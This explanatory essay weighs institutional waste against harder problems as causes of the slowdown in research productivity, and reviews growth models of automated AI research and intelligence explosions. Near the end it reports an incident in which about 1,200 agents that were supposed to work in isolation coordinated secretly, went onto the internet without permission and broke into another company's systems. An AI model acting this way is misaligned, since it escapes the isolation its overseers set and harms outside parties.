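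Waste that gets worse over time looks just like problems getting harder. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, adding 4% more researchers each year should make technology grow by 2.5% a year. But if bureaucracy also makes researchers 1.2% less efficient each year, technology grows by 1%, as before. Anyone who assumed that δ was constant would conclude that β was 2 and attribute the slower growth to harder problems. Yudkowsky thought people were making roughly this mistake, although he had no evidence that bureaucracy had grown at any particular rate.

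In this equation, exponentially growing effort eventually produces exponential progress, however large β is. The linear progress Chollet describes would require problems to get harder faster than any fixed β allows.

Bloom and colleagues estimated β by assuming that λ is 1. They got about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the US economy, so the returns to research are about 5 for chips and about a third for the economy. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold despite these high returns, because chip density doubled about twenty times over the period and each doubling increased the research needed for the next one by around 15%. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of technology multiplies the research needed for further growth by more than eight.

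Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put returns above 1.

A sudden change in research effort could make it possible to estimate λ separately from β. If a government doubled the number of researchers overnight, the rate of progress would immediately rise by 41% if λ were 0.5, but by only 15% if it were 0.2. The rate would then drift back towards its old level, with roughly half the increase gone after 35 years if λ were 0.5 and after 87 years if it were 0.2.

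Research budgets seldom double overnight. When they rise quickly, it is often because a field has started to look promising, which makes it hard to tell whether the money caused the progress. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed the methods and warned that such difficulties can make estimates "highly uncertain or unreliable".

### Studies of how science is organized

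Growth figures alone can't show whether waste or harder problems are slowing research, so the alternative is to look for particular kinds of waste. Planck's remark that new theories win when their opponents die, which Yudkowsky cited, is one of the easier ideas to test. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with the fields of similar scientists who lived.

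After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the field. Outsiders published about 8% more and drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leader.

This is good evidence that prominent scientists keep some useful work out of their fields, but not that they do so more than in the 1930s. If the problem has always been about this bad, it lowers δ and explains none of the slowdown. The outsiders were also presumably doing something else before they moved in, so science as a whole gained less than the field did.

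Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tested something closer to Yudkowsky's "hero theory", the idea that there is room for only a few people who matter. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate more on papers that are already famous, and new papers are less likely to join them. A likely reason is that nobody can read everything, so people fall back on work that everyone else knows.

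One would expect this if λ were well below 1, because adding researchers makes good ideas harder to notice. Unlike the loss from dominant scientists, the loss from crowding should get worse as fields grow. But citations measure attention, and researchers could keep citing the same old papers because those papers are right. Large fields also tend to be mature ones where the easy discoveries have already been made. The study therefore makes crowding a more plausible cause of the slowdown but doesn't provide a value for λ.

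Research teams have grown as well. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, compared teams of different sizes across more than 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. Their index counts a work as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on. Small teams scored higher, and large teams more often developed existing ideas. *Below the Surface* (2026), a review of weaknesses in scientific institutions, infers that the move to larger teams has shifted science from breakthroughs towards incremental results.

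Some evidence supports a shift of this kind. Funk and Owen-Smith (2017) analyzed 2.9 million US patents and found that disruptiveness declined between 1977 and 2005, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature. But the disruptiveness index has problems. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued that the decline reported in a later, larger study came from database entries with no references, which automatically count as highly disruptive and have become rarer.

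Even if the index measures disruption accurately, less disruption doesn't necessarily mean less progress. According to Hanson, most of the value of innovation comes from small improvements of the kind that large teams make.

It is also unclear whether large teams cause the slowdown or are a response to harder problems. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009), in his work on the "burden of knowledge", argued that as knowledge accumulates, people must learn more before they can add to it. They start original work later, specialize more narrowly, and need colleagues to cover what they don't know. If so, a funder who insisted on small teams might get teams that lacked the necessary skills.

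The burden of knowledge is hard to classify as either waste or harder problems. It grows as technology advances, so it raises β in economic data and looks like a property of the problems, but much of it comes from how people learn. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet has some force because an AI that could copy a trained mind would avoid the extra years of education. It would still face whatever difficulty remains once a researcher knows everything relevant.

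The average researcher may also have become less able. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) reasoned that the people best suited to research tend to choose it first. As research employs a larger share of the workforce, it takes in people with less aptitude, so a simple headcount overstates the growth in effort. They built a growth model in which workers choose their occupation, and used the distribution of earnings inside and outside research to estimate how researchers' average ability had changed. They concluded that it had fallen substantially and that this explained "a substantial portion" of the fall in research productivity.

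Suppose the number of researchers in the earlier example grows by 4% a year but effective effort grows by only 2%. Technology still grows by 1%, so the returns to research are 0.5 instead of 0.25, and ideas are getting harder to find, but more slowly than it seemed. Ekerdt and Wu also call this part of the decline transitional, because it comes from research taking up a growing share of the workforce, and that share can't grow forever.

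The estimate relies on a model and assumes that earnings are a reasonable guide to research ability, which is doubtful for academics who accept lower pay to do work they enjoy. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages, which may already correct for some of the effect. Falling average ability is also only loosely related to the waste Yudkowsky described, because a less able researcher may still contribute something, and reforming a university doesn't create more people as able as von Neumann.

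### How much of the slowdown is waste

No study here measures how much of the slowdown comes from waste and how much from harder problems. Ekerdt and Wu come closest, but the portion they identify comes from who does research, not from how institutions treat researchers. The studies of dominant scientists, crowded fields and large teams found signs of real losses but did not measure how much those losses have grown since the 1930s.

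Waste could explain the whole decline only if it had grown enormously. If half of all research effort was useful in the 1930s, a 41-fold fall would leave just over 1% useful today. Most of the losses on Yudkowsky's 2013 list can't have grown like that, because researchers in 1930 also slept, talked slowly and had brains that evolved for other purposes. Those losses could be as large as he thought without explaining any of the slowdown.

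The chip industry is probably the best evidence that harder problems matter a lot. Chip makers compete fiercely, can measure their progress precisely, and lose a lot of money if they fall behind, so they have strong reasons to remove waste. They still needed 18 times the research effort to keep improving at the same pace. But Yudkowsky had already made an exception for Intel, and most of science has weaker incentives and no measure of progress as good as the number of transistors on a chip.

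## Growth models of automated research, and what AI research agents have shown

If AI could do research, better technology would provide more researchers, who would improve the technology further. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) laid the foundation for the economics of this loop and derived conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. Charles Jones had already shaped the debate about research productivity with the research equation, and Benjamin Jones had done so with the burden of knowledge.

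They also gave a reason why it might not. The economist William Baumol observed that when some activities become much more efficient, the others take up a growing share of costs. Factories need fewer workers every decade, but a string quartet still needs four players. If AI makes most research tasks almost free, the pace of research will depend on the remaining tasks, which Aghion and colleagues describe as "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Häggström had raised the same problem in response to Yudkowsky's argument about self-improving AI.

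### The condition for acceleration

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, and let A stand for how efficiently the software uses its hardware. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort L equals some constant c times A. Putting this into the research equation gives

dA/dt = δ · c^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

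If the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates without more chips or human help. If they are below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work.

The two pairs of values in the earlier example (λ = 0.5 with β = 2, and λ = 0.2 with β = 0.8) fit the same history of growth, but they imply different future growth if AI researchers can avoid duplicating one another's work, which would raise λ to 1. The table shows how long each doubling of A takes compared with the doubling before it.

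| | β = 2 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AIs overlap as much as people do | 2.8 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| AIs do not overlap at all (λ = 1) | 2 times as long | 0.87 times as long |

Eliminating the overlap helps in both cases but produces acceleration only when β is 0.8. If β is above 1, better organization is not enough, because λ would also have to be above 1.

Removing a constant loss such as paperwork only raises δ. Doubling δ halves the time to reach any level of technology, but if progress was slowing down, it still slows down.

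The gain can still be enormous. Suppose β is 2, AIs do not overlap, and the first doubling takes a year. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the last, so ten doublings take 1,023 years. If δ were a thousand times higher, those ten doublings would take about one year and make the software about a thousand times better. The next doubling would take another year, and the one after that two years. A project that avoided most of civilization's waste might therefore get very far ahead without accelerating, if such large improvements are possible and nothing else runs short.

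### How fast progress might accelerate

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, applied this equation using averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months of full automation.

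A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Researchers would have to help one another more than they get in one another's way. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and Chan and colleagues warn that gains attributed to researchers in the estimates may have come from more chips. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping its ratio to β the same only lengthens the wait from 17 months to 23.

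The ratio itself matters much more. The central estimates of returns range from 1.2 to 1.9 across the three subfields, but for two of them the 90% interval extends below 1, where progress would slow. Returns could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's initial training.

The calculation assumes that every improvement reaches the AI researchers immediately. By the end of the 17 months, software would be doubling about every two weeks, yet training a leading model can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examined the effect of such delays by modelling the loop as a series of separate rounds. In the continuous equation, any λ above β makes A infinite on some finite date. Ord proved that with separate rounds this can happen only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly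 enough.

The delay matters even in forecasts where growth stays finite, as it did in Fermi's pile. If every round takes three months, progress can still accelerate, but only if each round multiplies A by more than the last one did. Developers can shorten the rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much shorter the rounds can get.

### Whether AI has to do every task

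Chan and colleagues' calculation starts after AI has taken over all AI research. Aghion and colleagues also emphasized full automation, because any essential task left to people would eventually hold back the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that progress can accelerate without full automation if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough.

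Tadepalli used tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to estimate how fast the human share of the work is shrinking. METR measures the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling automates 60% of the remaining work, so a human share of 10% would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two.

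The model also requires AI to use less compute per task as it learns to do more kinds of tasks, because the same chips have to cover more work. The returns to expanding the range of tasks and the returns to improving efficiency must each be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. It is also harder to judge, because published estimates of efficiency gains differ more than tenfold.

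Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs from plausible ranges. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model omits the computing power that experiments need and ranks tasks only by length. Choosing a good research direction might take an expert an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of programming.

### Whether AI already speeds up its own progress enough

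Cunningham and colleagues asked how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration now, while people still do much of the research. In the loop they studied, more research effort leads to better algorithms, which make AI more capable, which in turn adds to research effort. Each of these three steps has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output caused by a one per cent change in its input. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs.

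They put the first elasticity, the returns to research, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They had almost no evidence for the third, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to add about 15% to research effort. One point is the difference between Anthropic's AI models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

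Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be 4% per point.

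But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%. The threshold could also be lower. The paper lists one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research inputs only tripled, returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The calculation shows what to measure, but it isn't enough to determine whether AI is above or below the threshold.

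The paper also relates the third elasticity to spending, which suggests a larger gap. Estimates from 2023 imply that one point on the index is equivalent to running roughly 16% to 35% more copies of an AI. On those figures, running AI researchers would have to account for at least half of all research spending before the loop reached the threshold. Laboratories have not published that share. It was probably still small, but it is rising fast. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

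Progress can be very fast without passing this test, because companies keep buying more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the amount of AI work each unit of computing power supports grows about tenfold a year. AI research effort would then grow about 25-fold a year. Once that effort rivalled the human effort in science, research could speed up greatly even if AI improved at a steady rate.

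### Computing power, data and human judgment

Any of the three elasticities could fall as AI improves if other inputs, such as computing power for experiments, don't keep up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If larger models require proportionally larger experiments, a fixed supply of chips will limit progress no matter how many AI researchers share it. Researchers can already use very small models to predict some results for large ones, and making these predictions more reliable would ease the constraint.

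Past improvements in algorithms may also have depended on the growth of computing power. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues on a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attribute a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on a model's size, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips might therefore find much less to gain than the historical figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation. They suggest that developers looked for algorithms suited to large models because they expected to build large models, and would have looked for different ones if their hardware had been fixed.

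A shortage of data limits AI progress more in some fields than in others. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI can learn from its own attempts, because a computer can check quickly whether they worked. Progress in biology may have to wait for laboratory results. AI's skill at improving algorithms could therefore grow faster and faster, while its skill at other valuable work grows much more slowly.

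People would also remain a bottleneck if AI could run experiments but not decide which ones were worth running. Their advantage in making those decisions may not last. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

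### What agents do inside AI companies

The companies' own figures show agents doing a great deal of work under human direction. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that the company's research staff used 3.1 working days of agents' effort for every day of their own. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes.

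In OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex programming for the systems that run finished models.

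Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues collected, have a similar pattern. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision was much lower, though it rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

This is what we would expect from Aghion and colleagues' argument. Code has become plentiful, so the remaining work matters more. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and doubts that overall progress will grow as fast as its measures of activity. Its researchers also ran more experiments in 2026, but they had more computing power, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the agents.

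### How well groups of agents work together

Yudkowsky guessed in 2013 that a moderately well-funded project could afford as much computing power as civilization effectively applies to the problems that matter. Chan and colleagues made a related estimate for today's hardware. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day, and an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do what would be a day's research for a person. If AI were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than it does now, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers. That estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but even the low end is far more than the thousands of human researchers the leading companies employ. Yudkowsky's guess looks plausible on this evidence, although OpenAI has much more money than the project he described.

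How much 20 million AI researchers would achieve depends on λ. A thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress 32 times faster if λ is 0.5, but only four times faster if it is 0.2. Copies of the same model might duplicate each other's work even more than people do, because they have the same training and may have the same ideas.

Extra copies may also fail to make up for a lack of ability. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compared AI research to picking apples, with each AI able to reach only up to a certain height. Adding pickers clears the low branches sooner but doesn't bring higher apples within reach. This fits informal reports that agents improving an algorithm on their own soon run out of useful ideas. Tadepalli notes that the standard equation implies something hard to believe, that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led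 the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Agents can organize themselves without being asked to. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This weakens Hanson's argument that a large AI system would struggle to coordinate its parts. We can infer little about λ from it, because nobody knows how much less 100 agents would have achieved.

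The calibrations by Chan, Cunningham and Tadepalli all rely on records of research done mostly by people, so none of them measures λ for AI. AI's λ should be easier to measure than that of human scientists, since a company can double the number of agents on a project overnight. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly vary how much research labour and computing power teams get and compare their progress, using AI labour to keep the cost down. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers and the same number of chips.
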